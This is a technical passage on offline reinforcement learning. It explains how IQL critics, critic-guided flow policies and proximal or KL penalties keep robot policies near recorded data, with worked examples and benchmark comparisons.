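Improving the policy only once is a disadvantage when no recorded attempt is good from start to finish. For example, if one recording covers the first half of a maze and another covers the second half, a robot needs several rounds of backups to join them.

Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, allow many rounds without ever scoring an unrecorded action during training. Their method, IQL, adds a second network, V(s), which estimates the value of the better recorded actions in a state. With u = Q̄(s, a) − V(s), the two losses are:

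value loss = average over the data of |τ − 1[u < 0]| × u²

critic loss = average over the data of ( r + γ V(s′) − Q(s, a) )²

The term 1[u < 0] is 1 when the recorded action scores below V and 0 otherwise. With τ = 0.9, an action that scores above V has a weight of 0.9, and one that scores below it has a weight of 0.1. The value that minimises this asymmetric loss is called an expectile. It equals the mean at τ = 0.5 and approaches the maximum as τ approaches 1.

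The three recorded actions in the earlier one-state example were worth 0, 0.09 and 0.16. Their expectile is 0.083 at τ = 0.5, 0.139 at τ = 0.9 and 0.158 at τ = 0.99. The expectile never exceeds 0.16, whereas the straight-line critic would put 0.80 into a target if an actor chose a = 1. But V can't reflect the true optimum of 0.25, because no recorded action came close to it.

Applying the lopsided loss directly to the target r + γQ̄(s′, a′), using the recorded next action, would remove the need for V, but the critic would then overvalue actions that were followed by good luck. If a knock on the table once jolted the plug into the socket, for example, the critic would overvalue the movement that came just before. IQL instead trains the critic with an ordinary squared loss, which averages over such accidents, and applies the lopsided loss only to the choice among actions.

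IQL trains its policy last, by cloning the recorded actions with weights exp(β(Q(s, a) − V(s))), so better actions count for more. This step doesn't use the action gradient, and the policy never affects the critic. On nine D4RL locomotion datasets, IQL's total score was 692.4, about the same as the one-step method's 684.6. On six tasks in which a four-legged robot walks through a maze, IQL's total score was 378.0 out of a possible 600, compared with 125.3 for the one-step method. These maze datasets hold few or no near-optimal paths, so a method has to combine pieces of different attempts.

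### The slope remains free

The same critic can also train an actor by its gradient. *Test-time Offline Reinforcement Learning on Goal-related Experience* (2025) lists this as an alternative to weighted cloning, with a cloning term to keep the actor near the data. The critic's targets still don't use the actor's choices, so errors don't compound. But IQL trains Q only at recorded actions, so the data don't constrain its slope towards other actions. The unrestrained actors described earlier, which ended up near the limits of the action range, followed critics of this kind.

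Choi and colleagues compared two ways of training a policy with an IQL critic on expert data for the hopper and the cheetah. Weighted cloning kept a high return, while following the critic's gradient with a cloning term failed. Both policies used the same nominal setting, which allows different amounts of movement under the two objectives, so a stronger cloning term might have prevented the failure.

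Policies trained by weighted cloning can also choose actions unlike those in the data. *Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* defined a region containing 95% of a cloned policy's actions and measured how often each policy's actions fell outside it. The rate was 6.8% for the cloned policy, 16.8% for an actor that maximised the critic under a behaviour penalty, and 31.3% for an actor trained by weighted cloning. Large weights on a few rare recorded actions may partly explain the last figure.

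Best-of-N selection among cloned actions does not use the critic's gradient. In the same study, replacing the critic-guided actor with this selection raised the average success rate of an IQL critic from 47.89% to 68.49% on 30 OGBench tasks. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) similarly ranks only candidates from a model anchored to clinicians' decisions, because its critic outputs a value for all 25 possible treatments but has training targets only for those that clinicians gave.

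## What goes wrong when a critic guides a half-generated action?

A critic can guide a flow policy's action at each step of its generation, but an ordinary critic is trained only on finished actions. An action chunk of 35 numbers starts as 35 draws from a standard normal distribution. If the robot accepts commands between −1 and 1, about eleven of those numbers start outside that range. The critic's gradient at such a point is therefore evaluated outside its training data, however well the critic fits that data.

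### The guidance rule

Zhou and colleagues define the improved policy as the one that maximises this quantity in each state:

average of Q(s, a) under π − β × KL(π ‖ behaviour policy)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and β sets the price of moving away. At the maximum, Q(s, a) − β log(π / behaviour policy) has the same value for every action, which means that

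π(a | s) ∝ behaviour policy(a | s) × exp(Q(s, a)/β)

Suppose the critic scores left at 0.5 and right at 0.6 in the earlier example of reaching around a mug, where the demonstrators went left and right equally often. With β = 0.1, right becomes 2.7 times as probable as left, so the improved policy goes right 73% of the time. With β = 1, it goes right about 52% of the time. An action that the behaviour policy never takes keeps a probability of zero, whatever its score.

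Taking logarithms and differentiating with respect to the action gives

∇a log π = ∇a log(behaviour policy) + (1/β) ∇a Q

The first term on the right is the direction in which the behaviour policy's actions become more probable. Zhou and colleagues treat the flow policy's velocity v as standing for this term, so the critic's gradient is simply added to the velocity. With t = 0 for pure noise, t = 1 for the finished action and a step of length δ, the update is

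a(t + δ) = a(t) + δ × ( v(s, a(t), t) + (1/β) g )

where g is an estimate of the critic's gradient and 1/β is the guidance weight. The exact derivation, which *QPILOTS* (2026) sets out, also multiplies the guidance by (1 − t)/t, which is infinite at the start and zero at the end. Neither method uses that factor in practice. Zhou and colleagues keep the weight constant, and *QPILOTS* scales the guidance to the length of the velocity. The exact rule can't give any probability to actions the behaviour policy never takes, but these approximations can.

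### What an unfinished action is worth

The value of a half-generated action depends on what it will become. *Analytic Energy-Guided Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the correct guidance at a noisy action, which in the notation used here is the gradient of

log of the average of exp(Q(s, a)/β) over the finished actions a that the noisy action could come from

A single number represents the arm's path, with −1 for left, 1 for right and 0 for straight into the mug. The critic scores left at 0 and right at 1. Halfway through generation, a noisy action of 0 is equally likely to have come from left or right. Moving the noisy action to 0.1 raises the probability of "right" from 50% to 60%. With β = 1, the correct guidance at 0 is 0.92, towards the right. The critic's slope at 0 could be anything, because no demonstrator drove into the mug.

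### Five ways to get the gradient

The cheapest option is to evaluate the critic's gradient at the noisy action anyway. This costs one backward pass through the critic per step.

A more principled option is to run the remaining flow steps, score the finished action, and differentiate the score back to the noisy action. *Diffusion Policies as an Expressive Policy Class for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) used backpropagation through the whole denoising chain to train a policy. Guiding a ten-step generation this way takes 55 evaluations of the velocity network instead of 10, each followed by a backward pass.

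A shortcut is to estimate the finished action in one large step, â = a(t) + (1 − t) v(s, a(t), t), and differentiate the critic there. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the noisy action is

Jᵀ ∇Q(s, â)

where J, the Jacobian, is the matrix that describes how each number in â changes with each number in a(t). Computing it requires a backward pass through the policy as well as the critic. The fourth option replaces J with the identity matrix, so the critic's gradient at â goes directly into the update. This is the method that Zhou and colleagues propose, under the name Q-Guided Flow (QGF).

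The last option is to train a critic on noisy actions. *Contrastive Energy Prediction for Exact Energy-Guided Diffusion Sampling in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) needs three networks: the behaviour model, the critic and a model of the guidance at each noise level. *Actor-Critic without Actor* (2025) also trains a critic at every noise level, but generates actions from that critic's gradient with no separate policy network. The extra training can take a lot of compute. *ProgressVLA* (2026) used 160 GPU-hours to prepare a noise-aware evaluator for a robot model.

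The training target can also make the guidance wrong. A simple method trains a second critic to predict Q(s, a) from a noisy version of a, so it learns the plain average of the possible scores. In the mug example with β = 0.1, the guidance from that average is 10 at the midpoint, where the correct value is 2.

### The comparison on OGBench

Zhou and colleagues tested all five methods on 20 tasks from four OGBench environments: two in which a robot arm arranges cubes, one with a button puzzle, and one with several household objects. They used datasets of 100 million transitions because the performance of similar methods had saturated on the standard sets of 1 to 3 million. The policy cloned chunks of five actions and generated them in ten flow steps. Every method used the same in-sample critic, trained with IQL. They tuned each method's settings on two of the five tasks in each environment,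 then ran it on all five tasks with ten random seeds.

| Success rate (%) | Three cubes | Four cubes | Puzzle | Scene | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient at the noisy action | 50.3 | 3.9 | 33.9 | 86.9 | 43.8 |
| Whole chain | 60.7 | 8.2 | 18.3 | 68.3 | 38.9 |
| One step, with Jacobian | 62.1 | 9.9 | 33.1 | 88.4 | 48.4 |
| One step, no Jacobian (QGF) | 70.1 | 6.9 | 47.6 | 87.0 | 52.9 |
| Critic trained on noisy actions | 37.1 | 1.6 | 44.4 | 85.9 | 42.3 |
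| Gradient steps on the finished action | 18.5 | 0.4 | 7.2 | 20.9 | 11.8 |

QGF has the highest mean, but its lead over the version with the Jacobian comes entirely from the three-cube tasks and the puzzle. The best method that trained the policy against the critic averaged 51.1%, and it also used a one-step estimate of the finished action.

The gradient at the noisy action did better on average than backpropagation through the whole chain, although it did worse in both cube environments. It did far worse as a training signal, with two methods that train a policy to follow such gradients averaging 4.6% and 10.7%. The first method did best at the lowest setting in its tuning range in three of the four environments, so a wider search might have helped it.

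The last row of the table shows the simplest form of guidance, described earlier. It probably did poorly because nothing pulls its actions back toward the data. Guidance during generation alternates with the policy's own velocity, which can undo part of a bad push in later steps. But the smallest step size tried, 0.01, was the best in every environment, so even smaller steps might have done better.

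In a harder test, with 25 goal-reaching tasks and up to a billion transitions, the noisy-action gradient beat QGF on the easiest environment, a puzzle, but QGF was the best gradient method on the harder environments.

### Higher scores from the critic, fewer successes

Zhou and colleagues also recorded the critic's scores for each method's final actions. They used best-of-N as a reference because it is known to find high-scoring actions. QGF scored close to best-of-N and higher than the other estimators except guidance at noisy actions, which scored even higher than best-of-N but succeeded less often than QGF.

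Across 256 observations from the 20 tasks, the noisy-action gradient produced the actions furthest from both the best-of-N choice and the nearest action in the dataset. Together with the lower success rate, this drift suggests that much of the extra score came from overestimation rather than a better search.

Drift doesn't explain all the differences in the table. Whole-chain gradients led to actions closer to the data but still did worse on the puzzle and the scene, because the gradients were unstable. When Zhou and colleagues added a little noise to a half-generated action and recomputed the gradient, the direction of the whole-chain gradient changed a great deal, while QGF's changed least.

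### Why the cruder estimate did better

The mug example suggests a possible explanation. If the recorded actions are exactly −1 and 1, the flow carries every noisy action above 0 to 1 and every one below 0 to −1. A small change to the noisy action then has no effect on the result unless it crosses 0, where the result jumps. The gradient through the whole chain is therefore zero except at 0, where it is undefined. Real actions are more spread out, which makes the jump less abrupt but may not remove it.

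The one-step Jacobian has a milder form of the same problem. At t = 0.7 in this example, it is 7.8 at a noisy action of 0 and about 0.01 at 0.5, so the strength of the guidance varies by a factor of 600 between two nearby points. Further tests by Zhou and colleagues are consistent with this. Performance returned to QGF's level when they orthogonalised the Jacobian, which keeps its rotation and discards its scaling, and when they used the identity plus a tenth of the Jacobian. Averaging the Jacobian over slightly perturbed actions did not bring performance back to that level.

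They also tried running the full chain to find the finished action, then using the critic's gradient there without a Jacobian. This did worse than QGF, and they suspect the one-step estimate is better at choosing between kinds of action. For a noisy action of −0.2 at t = 0.5, the full chain ends at −1, where the critic's slope shows only how to adjust a reach to the left. The one-step estimate is −0.38, where the slope may point toward a reach to the right.

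But −0.38 is also an action nobody took. The one-step estimate is an average of the possible finished actions, and *QPILOTS* notes that this biases the guidance when there are several distinct possibilities. QGF therefore still queries the critic at some OOD actions, although it stays closer to the data than the noisy-action gradient does.

### The guidance weight, the data and the critic

In most of the environments, raising the guidance weight greatly improved QGF's performance up to a point, then made it worse. The best weight was 0.02 for the puzzle and 0.12, the largest value tried, for the scene.

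How much guidance a task tolerates seems to depend on the data's coverage. Yao and colleagues ran QGF with their own critics and one random seed. On narrow OGBench data, success peaked at 7.8% with a guidance weight of 0.03 and fell to zero with a weight of 1. On broad exploratory data for a simulated four-legged robot, the return only fell from 703 at a weight of 0.1 to 624 at a weight of 1. The two tasks' rewards differ in scale, so the weights aren't strictly comparable, but one would expect this contrast if broad data constrain the critic's slope in more directions.

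Zhou and colleagues varied coverage by training the critic on all, half or a quarter of the data while keeping the policy fixed. Reducing the critic's data hurt performance on some tasks but not others. Reducing the policy's data while keeping the critic fixed barely changed the results. The critic was therefore more sensitive than the policy to the amount of data, at least at this scale. Even a quarter of one of these datasets is 25 million transitions, many times the size of the standard datasets.

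QGF also worked with a bootstrapped critic, whose targets use actions sampled from a policy, in this case a flow policy trained with the critic's gradient by adjoint matching. On the 20 tasks, with four seeds, QGF with this critic did much better than QGF with the IQL critic, and better than the adjoint-matching policy. The sampling policy stayed close to the behaviour policy and the data were plentiful, so the result does not necessarily contradict the case for in-sample critics. The bootstrapped critic also averaged ten networks, while the IQL critic took the minimum of two, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of bootstrapping.

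Plain best-of-4 did worse than QGF, while best-of-16 did slightly better but used far more compute. Combining guidance with selection, by choosing the best of four guided actions, matched best-of-16.

### Tests by other groups

The ranking of the estimators changes somewhat on large robot models. In *Adjoint Guidance Flow*, Kim, Jun and colleagues (2026) guided three pretrained models on nine groups of simulated manipulation tasks, with one weight tuned for each group. Guidance raised average success slightly, from 68.4% to 69.3% using the one-step gradient with its Jacobian, and to 70.4% without the Jacobian.

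The guidance weight was difficult to choose. In one group of tasks, QGF reached 77.6% when each task had its own best weight. When Kim and colleagues chose the weight using the other tasks in the group, QGF reached 69.6%, while the unguided policy reached 71.6%. On a real robot arm, with a weight carried over from simulation, QGF succeeded in 68.0% of 75 trials, compared with 66.7% without guidance.

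Their own method trains a small network to predict the whole-chain gradient, using Jacobians averaged over perturbed actions. Its results in simulation were statistically indistinguishable from QGF's, but it reached 84.0% on the real arm, also with a weight from simulation. So the whole-chain gradient can be useful if a network learns a smoothed version of it in advance.

Best-of-N did badly in one robot setting, in contrast to its results on OGBench. With the largest of the three robot models, success on one group of tasks was 75.4% without a critic, 10.4% with best-of-4 and 0.6% with best-of-16, while the critic's predicted gain from selection kept growing. A rough calculation shows how selecting among a policy's own samples can lower success this much. Suppose 1% of the policy's chunks ruin the attempt, an attempt takes 30 chunks, and the critic always picks a ruinous chunk when one is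 among the candidates. The success rate would then be 74% without selection, 30% with four candidates and 0.8% with sixteen. The same critic was useful for guidance, perhaps because guidance only makes small corrections to a single sample.

*QPILOTS* compared a one-step estimate that keeps the Jacobian with a more exact estimate that averages over several samples of the possible finished actions and needs an additional network. On 50 OGBench tasks, the one-step estimate reached 44% after offline training and 89% after further online training, while the more exact estimate reached 48% and 90%. Three methods that rely on critics of noisy actions reached 30% to 37% offline and 58% to 67% online, according to figures from an earlier study. The good results with the Jacobian don't necessarily conflict with those of Zhou and colleagues, because *QPILOTS* rescales the guidance at every step, which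 removes most of the Jacobian's erratic scaling.

### Using the Jacobian as a filter

Liu and colleagues argue the opposite, that the Jacobian contains exactly the information the critic lacks. For a perfectly trained flow, the Jacobian equals, after rescaling, the covariance of the possible finished actions divided by the variance of the noise. This ratio is about zero in directions where the recorded actions never vary and about one along a smooth surface of recorded actions, so multiplying the critic's gradient by the Jacobian removes the part the data leave undetermined. Between two separate clusters of actions, though, the covariance is large, which would explain the erratic values at early, noisy steps. Liu and colleagues avoid those steps by starting from a finished action and computing the Jacobian at a low noise level, equivalent to t = 0.9.

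After a step along the filtered gradient, the method passes the action through the flow's one-step estimate, which moves it back towards the data. In a 16-dimensional test problem where the true value surface was known, plain gradient ascent produced actions that the critic scored at 1.50 but whose true value was −16.8. With the filter alone, the critic's score was 0.68 and the true value was −0.58. With the move back towards the data added, the score and the true value differed by at most 0.07.

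The move back also mattered more than the filter in simulated robot tasks, where Liu and colleagues trained policies on the corrected actions. Omitting the move back lowered success by 8.6 to 14.6 percentage points, while omitting the filter lowered it by 1.9 to 4.3, which is within the variation across three seeds. In 60 trials of inserting a real plug, the full method raised success from 55.0% to 76.7% without retraining the policy. The best rival form of guidance reached 63.3%, which is not significantly different from the full method at that number of trials. The filter also becomes less effective as the number of values per action grows. With 512 values, it let through at least 84% of the gradient component it should have removed.

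Simpler safeguards limit the size of the critic's gradient or where the critic is queried. *Guided Action Flow* (2026) uses the one-step gradient without the Jacobian and caps its norm at 1 for a whole action chunk. *QF3* (2026), which trains the policy instead of guiding it at run time, uses the critic's gradient only while the one-step estimate stays near the recorded action. Farther away, only the pull back towards the recorded action remains.

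## How does a proximal penalty keep actions near the data?

A proximal penalty grows as an action moves away from the recorded actions. This limits how far the action can follow the critic's slope, but leaves the critic and its errors unchanged.

### The basic case

Let b be the recorded action in some state, and suppose the program picks the action a that maximises

Q(a) − λ(a − b)²

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the penalty keeps a close to b, a straight line approximates the critic well, so Q(a) ≈ Q(b) + g(a − b), where g is the critic's slope at b. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Policy Improvement Operators*, justify the approximation in the same way: a policy that has to stay near the behaviour policy only needs the critic to be roughly linear there. The derivative of the objective is then g − 2λ(a − b), which is zero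 at

a = b + g/(2λ)

So the action moves by the slope divided by 2λ. With several coordinates, g is the action gradient and the formula is the same.

In the earlier one-state example, the true value is a − a², the critic's slope is 0.8 everywhere, and the recorded actions average 0.1. With b = 0.1, the chosen action is 0.1 + 0.4/λ. The last two columns of the table show the effect of the same penalty when the critic is exactly right.

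| λ | Action | Critic's estimate | True value | Action with an exact critic | Its true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.148 | 0.17 | 0.139 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.09 | 0.37 | 0.232 |
| 0.4 | 1.00 (the limit) | 0.80 | 0 | 0.39 | 0.237 |

With λ = 1 the action lands on the true optimum, and with λ = 0.5 it does no better than the behaviour action, whose value is 0.09. The step-length bound of Yao and colleagues gives the same threshold of λ = 0.5. At a = 0.1 the critic's slope happens to be exact, so any step shorter than 0.8 raises the true value, and the penalised step is shorter than that when λ is above 0.5. But the bound depends on how the true value curves beyond the data, which the critic can't learn from the records.

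Landing on the optimum at λ = 1 is also a coincidence. With an exact critic, the action would have stopped at 0.3, because the critic's slope shrinks as the action approaches the optimum. *Proximal Action Replacement for Behavior Cloning Actor-Critic in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains why this happens in general. An exact critic's slope is zero at the true optimum, but the penalty still pulls towards the recorded action, so the action stops short unless the recorded action is itself optimal. One has to weigh this shortfall against the protection the penalty gives when the critic is wrong.

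The penalty also doesn't change the direction of the step. In the earlier two-coordinate example, the critic is u + 0.75v, the true value is u − 5v², and the data lie only where v = 0. Starting from zero, the penalised action is (1, 0.75)/(2λ). With λ = 0.5 this is (1, 0.75), whose true value is −1.81. With λ = 5 it is (0.1, 0.075), whose true value is 0.072. Both steps move 0.75 times as far along v as along u, but the shorter one does less harm because the loss grows with the square of v while the gain grows only in proportion to u.

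### Putting the critic and the penalty on one scale

Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, added this penalty to TD3, a standard actor-critic algorithm. Their method, TD3+BC, trains the actor to maximise

average over the data of ( c Q(s, π(s)) − ‖π(s) − a‖² )

where a is the recorded action. The weight c is on the critic here, so c = 1/λ. The method needs no model of the behaviour policy, and the change takes one line of code. If the data contain several actions for the same state, the penalty is smallest at their average, which is why b was 0.1 in the example.

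The right weight depends on the size of the rewards. If actions lie between −1 and 1, the squared distance is at most 4 per coordinate, while Q can have any magnitude. Multiplying every reward by 10 in the one-state example raises the slope to 8. With λ = 1 the formula then gives 4.1, so the action goes to its limit of 1, although the task is the same as before. Fujimoto and Gu therefore set

c = α / (average of |Q(s, a)| over the batch)

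with α = 2.5. Multiplying the rewards by 10 now multiplies both Q and the divisor by 10, and the two cancel.

This makes the penalty independent of the reward's scale, but not strong enough. The critic's average score for the three recorded actions is 0.083, so α = 2.5 corresponds to λ = 0.033, and the action still goes to the limit. After the division, the penalty's effect depends on how steep the critic is relative to its average value, and here the slope is almost ten times the average. In a long task, a single action usually changes the return by only a small fraction, so the same α restrains the actor much more.

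Dividing by |Q| also makes the method sensitive to a constant added to the reward. Suppose the one-state example were part of a continuing task, and every step gave an extra reward of 0.02. With γ = 0.99, every value rises by 2 and the best policy stays the same. But the average |Q| rises to 2.083, λ becomes 0.83, and the chosen action falls from 1 to 0.58. An extra 0.1 per step would lower it to 0.20.

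Park, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *An Augmented Lagrangian Approach to Lifted Bellman Linear Programming*, remove this dependence by dividing by the average size of the advantage, Q(s, π(s)) − V(s). Adding a constant to both Q and V leaves their difference unchanged. With the same critic, the new divisor raised the best average success rate for a single α from 29.5% to 49.3% and narrowed the range of useful settings.

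The basic case of a state with one recorded action b suggests why. V is then the critic's score for b, so the advantage is g(a − b). If every state in the batch looked like this, the slope would cancel and the action would settle at a distance of 1/√(2α) from b, where α is now the weight on the penalty. Real batches mix steep and flat states, so the slopes cancel only on average.

### Penalties on whole distributions

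A policy that outputs a probability distribution needs a penalty on the distance between distributions. Wu, Tucker and Nachum (2019), in *Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning*, put many such methods into one framework, BRAC. With D as a measure of how far the policy π is from the behaviour policy in a state, the actor maximises

average of Q(s, a) under π − β D(s)

and the critic's training target can include the penalty too:

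r + γ ( Q̄(s′, a′) − β D(s′) )

The penalty in the actor's objective affects bootstrapping indirectly, by keeping the policy that chooses a′ closer to the data, while the penalty in the target lowers the target itself. In the earlier plug example, the critic's estimate for an unrecorded hard push was 0.9 although the true value was 0.5, which made the target 0.891. If D(s′) is 2 and β is 0.1, the penalty lowers the target to 0.99 × (0.9 − 0.1 × 2) = 0.693, which is still above the correct value of 0.495.

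Including the penalty in the critic's target makes it work like a negative reward that adds up over time. If βD is 0.1 at every future step, it lowers the critic's estimate by about 10, so the policy also learns to avoid states where it would later have to depart from the data. Wu and colleagues found that this was usually slightly better, though somewhat more sensitive to its settings.

A common choice for D is the KL divergence, the average under π of log π(a|s) − log(behaviour policy). If both policies are bell curves with the same standard deviation σ, this equals the squared distance between their centres divided by 2σ². The penalised step is then

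a − b = g σ²/β

in each coordinate. Compared with the plain squared distance, there is an extra factor of σ², so the policy can move far in coordinates where the recorded actions vary widely and hardly at all where they don't.

This matters most in directions that the data leave undetermined. Suppose the recorded actions in the two-coordinate example have a standard deviation of 0.5 in u and 0.01 in v. With β = 0.25, the step is 1 in u and 0.0003 in v, and the true value is 1.00. With the same critic and the same wrong slope, the squared-distance penalty that allowed the same movement in u gave a true value of −1.81. The improvement depends on a good estimate of the behaviour policy's spread in each coordinate, which is the kind of information Liu and colleagues took from a flow policy's Jacobian.

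The order of the two policies in the KL divergence also matters. In the mug example, demonstrators reach left (−1) or right (1) equally often. If each cluster has a standard deviation of 0.2, a policy of the same width centred on 1 has a KL divergence of 0.69 from the behaviour policy, while one centred on 0, which drives into the mug, has 9.1. So this penalty lets the policy choose a side. Ordinary cloning minimises the divergence in the opposite order, which penalises a policy for leaving out recorded actions, so a single bell curve of fixed width does best in the middle. The squared distance in TD3+BC also favours the middle, since its average is 1 at an action of 0 and 2 at either demonstrated action.

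Wu and colleagues compared the KL divergence with the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other, and the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares samples from the two policies using a similarity function. They found that none was consistently better. Zhang, Kuppannagari and Prasanna (2021), in *BRAC+*, argue that MMD can fail badly when the data contain several distinct behaviours. They computed it for a behaviour policy with clusters at −2 and 2, and found that it favoured a narrow policy near 0, where recorded actions are rare. The two results are compatible because each of Wu and colleagues' datasets came from one partly trained agent with added noise, which probably produced few states with two separate clusters.

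### A reference for every noise vector

Flow Q-Learning, the method of Park and colleagues, handles several clusters without computing any probabilities. It trains a flow policy only to imitate the data. At the same time, a second policy, which turns a noise vector z into an action in one step, learns to maximise

average over s and z of ( Q(s, one-step action from z) − λ ‖one-step action from z − flow action from z‖² )

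This is the basic case again, with b replaced by the action that the flow would generate from the same noise. In the mug example, noise that leads the flow to the left has −1 as its reference, and noise that leads it to the right has 1. Each reach can then shift by the critic's slope divided by 2λ, and nothing pulls the policy towards the middle.

Training on such a penalty moves actions, whereas the exponential reweighting described earlier changes how often the policy takes them. When the critic scored left at 0.5 and right at 0.6, reweighting with β = 0.1 made the robot go right 73% of the time. With the penalty, the one-step policy doesn't change if the critic is flat around both reaches, because the slope at each reference is zero and doesn't reflect the higher score on the right. If the critic sloped all the way from left to right, moving an action across would incur a penalty of 4λ.

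Park and colleagues show that the penalty is an upper bound on the squared Wasserstein distance between the two policies. That distance pairs the two policies' actions so that the average squared distance between them is as small as possible, while the penalty pairs the actions that come from the same noise vector. If the one-step policy sent "left" noise to the right and "right" noise to the left, the two distributions would be identical and the Wasserstein distance would be 0, but the penalty would be 4. So the bound can be loose, and the penalty limits drift more than a direct penalty on the Wasserstein distance would.

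A Wasserstein penalty grows with an action's distance from the data, so it is small for an action just outside the data and large for a distant one. The KL divergence is infinite for both if the behaviour policy never takes them.

Flow Q-Learning trains its critic on ordinary bootstrapped targets, taking the next action in each target from the one-step policy. It doesn't normalise Q by default, so the suitable λ depends on the size of the returns. Park and colleagues searched values of λ from 3 to 1,000 on most tasks, but from 1,000 to 30,000 on D4RL's robot-hand tasks, where returns are much larger. They recommend normalising Q on new tasks and starting with λ between 0.03 and 10.

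### A budget along the generation path

One can also penalise the whole process by which a flow policy generates an action. Dong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching*, fine-tune a pretrained flow policy this way. They generate actions with fresh noise added at every step, in amounts that leave the distribution of finished actions unchanged. Each step then draws from a bell curve of known width, and the KL divergence between the fine-tuned and the pretrained process has a simple estimate:

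path KL ≈ average over generated paths of the sum over steps of δ × t/(1 − t) × ‖v − v₀‖²

Here v and v₀ are the fine-tuned and pretrained velocities, t is the time, and δ is the step length. The same difference in velocity counts 81 times as much at t = 0.9 as at t = 0.1, because early steps contain so much noise that a change in velocity has little effect on where they lead. Dong and colleagues prove that the divergence between the two policies' finished actions is at most the path KL, so limiting the path KL also limits that divergence.

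The designer chooses a budget for the path KL, and training adjusts the price β to meet it:

β ← max(0, β + step size × (path KL − budget))

The penalty weight rises if the policy moves too far and falls if the policy stays well within the limit. Dong and colleagues call this a trust region, a term that more often means a limit on how far one update can move a policy from its previous version. Their penalty instead keeps the policy near the pretrained policy, which never changes.

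Some methods adjust the penalty weight β because no fixed value both makes good use of an accurate critic and protects against an inaccurate one. Critic errors enter the reweighted policy through an exponential. If the critic is wrong by at most ε everywhere, the KL divergence between its policy and the one an exact critic would produce is at most 2ε/β. In the mug example, suppose ε is 0.05. With β = 0.1, the robot should go right 73% of the time, but critic errors can move that figure anywhere from 50% to 88%. With β = 1, the correct figure is 52% and errors can only move it between 50% and 55%, but the policy hardly uses the critic.

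Where β enters the calculation also matters. In this method, the network's target at time t is a change in velocity equal to (1 − t)/(βt) times the critic's gradient, carried back from the finished action, so doubling β halves the target. The more usual approach leaves the target alone and adds β × path KL to the loss, so that training balances the penalty against the critic. Dong and colleagues compared the two on simulated manipulation tasks, with a path KL budget of 0.1 and the same rule for adjusting β. The path KL stayed close to the budget when β was part of the target, but when β was only a weight in the loss, the path KL drifted well above the budget and success rates fell.

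### Penalty, constraint and reweighting

A penalty lowers the objective more the further an action is from the data, while a hard constraint sets a maximum distance. In the one-state example, the rule |a − 0.1| ≤ 0.4 gives a = 0.5 for any critic that slopes upwards, even if the rewards are multiplied by 10. The penalised action moves in proportion to the slope, so it goes furthest where the critic is steepest, and very steep slopes are often wrong. But a constraint moves the action the maximum distance even when the slope is too small to be meaningful. With a slope of 0.01, a penalty with λ = 1 moves the action by 0.005, while the constraint moves it by 0.4.

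In any state, the penalty gives the same action as the constraint if its weight is λ = g/(2 × allowed distance). This weight varies between states because g does.

Some methods build the limit into the policy. An early method by Fujimoto and colleagues samples actions from a model of the data and shifts each coordinate by at most 0.05 in its standard setting. A more common approach adjusts the penalty's weight during training, as in the path-KL method. This controls only the average divergence over many states, so the policy can stay close to the data in most states and move far from it in a few.

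Adjusting the penalty weight during training does not guarantee that the policy meets the constraint. Wu and colleagues tested the method of Kumar and colleagues, which raises the weight when the MMD between the policies exceeds a threshold. At the recommended threshold, the weight kept rising throughout training, which implies that the policy almost never met the constraint, so in practice the method was using a large penalty. A fixed weight performed slightly but consistently better. Zhang and colleagues prefer an adjustable weight because it is hard to tell from a fixed one how far the policy will move, and Dong and colleagues' experiments also favour adjustment. The disagreement may be mostly about whether the policy can meet the threshold and whether the penalty is strong enough to enforce it.

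The reweighted policy from which Zhou and colleagues derived their guidance rule solves the KL-penalised problem exactly, and IQL's weighted cloning approximates that solution. Both use the critic's scores but not its gradient.

*Value Flows* interprets best-of-N selection as an implicit constraint, whose size depends only on N. If no two candidates have the same score, the KL divergence between the selected actions and the policy that proposed them is log N − (N − 1)/N, which is 1.84 for N = 16.

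### Estimating the behaviour policy

TD3+BC needs only the recorded actions, and the other methods need some model of the behaviour policy:

- The KL penalty needs the probability that the behaviour policy gives to any action the actor might choose. One fits a model to the data by maximum likelihood and averages over many sampled actions, since a few samples give a noisy estimate.
- MMD needs samples from both policies, so it also requires a cloned policy.
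- Flow Q-Learning needs a cloned flow policy but no probabilities. It has to run the flow's ten steps during training to produce each reference action.
- The path KL needs the pretrained velocity at each step, which the training loss already computes.

Zhang and colleagues reduce the computation needed for the KL penalty by using a variational autoencoder, a model that encodes each action as a few hidden numbers and decodes it again. The autoencoder gives an upper bound on the KL divergence that is computable with formulas for bell curves. They argue that the gap between this bound and the true divergence is constant and can be absorbed into the threshold. But the gap depends on the actions sampled from the policy being trained, so it may change as the policy changes.

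In some versions, Wu and colleagues replace the behaviour model with a discriminator, a network trained to tell the two policies' actions apart. These versions were more sensitive to their settings, possibly because the actor and the discriminator train against each other.

Whether the penalty protects the actor can depend on the type of model fitted to the recorded actions. Reweighting the three recorded actions 0, 0.1 and 0.2 can never produce an action above 0.2, however small β is. If one instead fits a bell curve to them, with a variance of 0.0067, reweighting it with the straight-line critic shifts its centre by 0.0053/β. With β = 0.01 the centre is at 0.63, and with β = 0.005 it is at 1.17, beyond the action limit. This happens because a bell curve gives every action some probability, and a steep enough exponential weight can make any of them likely. The exact solution stays within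 the support of the model, which may be much wider than the support of the data.

### The critic's values can still diverge

Keeping the policy near the data weakens the feedback loop between actor and critic without necessarily breaking it. In the earlier divergence example, the critic is Q = wa, the only record has action 0.5, all rewards are zero, and the correct w is 0. Suppose the reference action in the next state is also 0.5. The critic's slope is w, so the penalised policy takes the action 0.5 + w/(2λ) there. The target exceeds the critic's current estimate, and w grows, when

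0.99 × (0.5 + w/(2λ)) > 0.5

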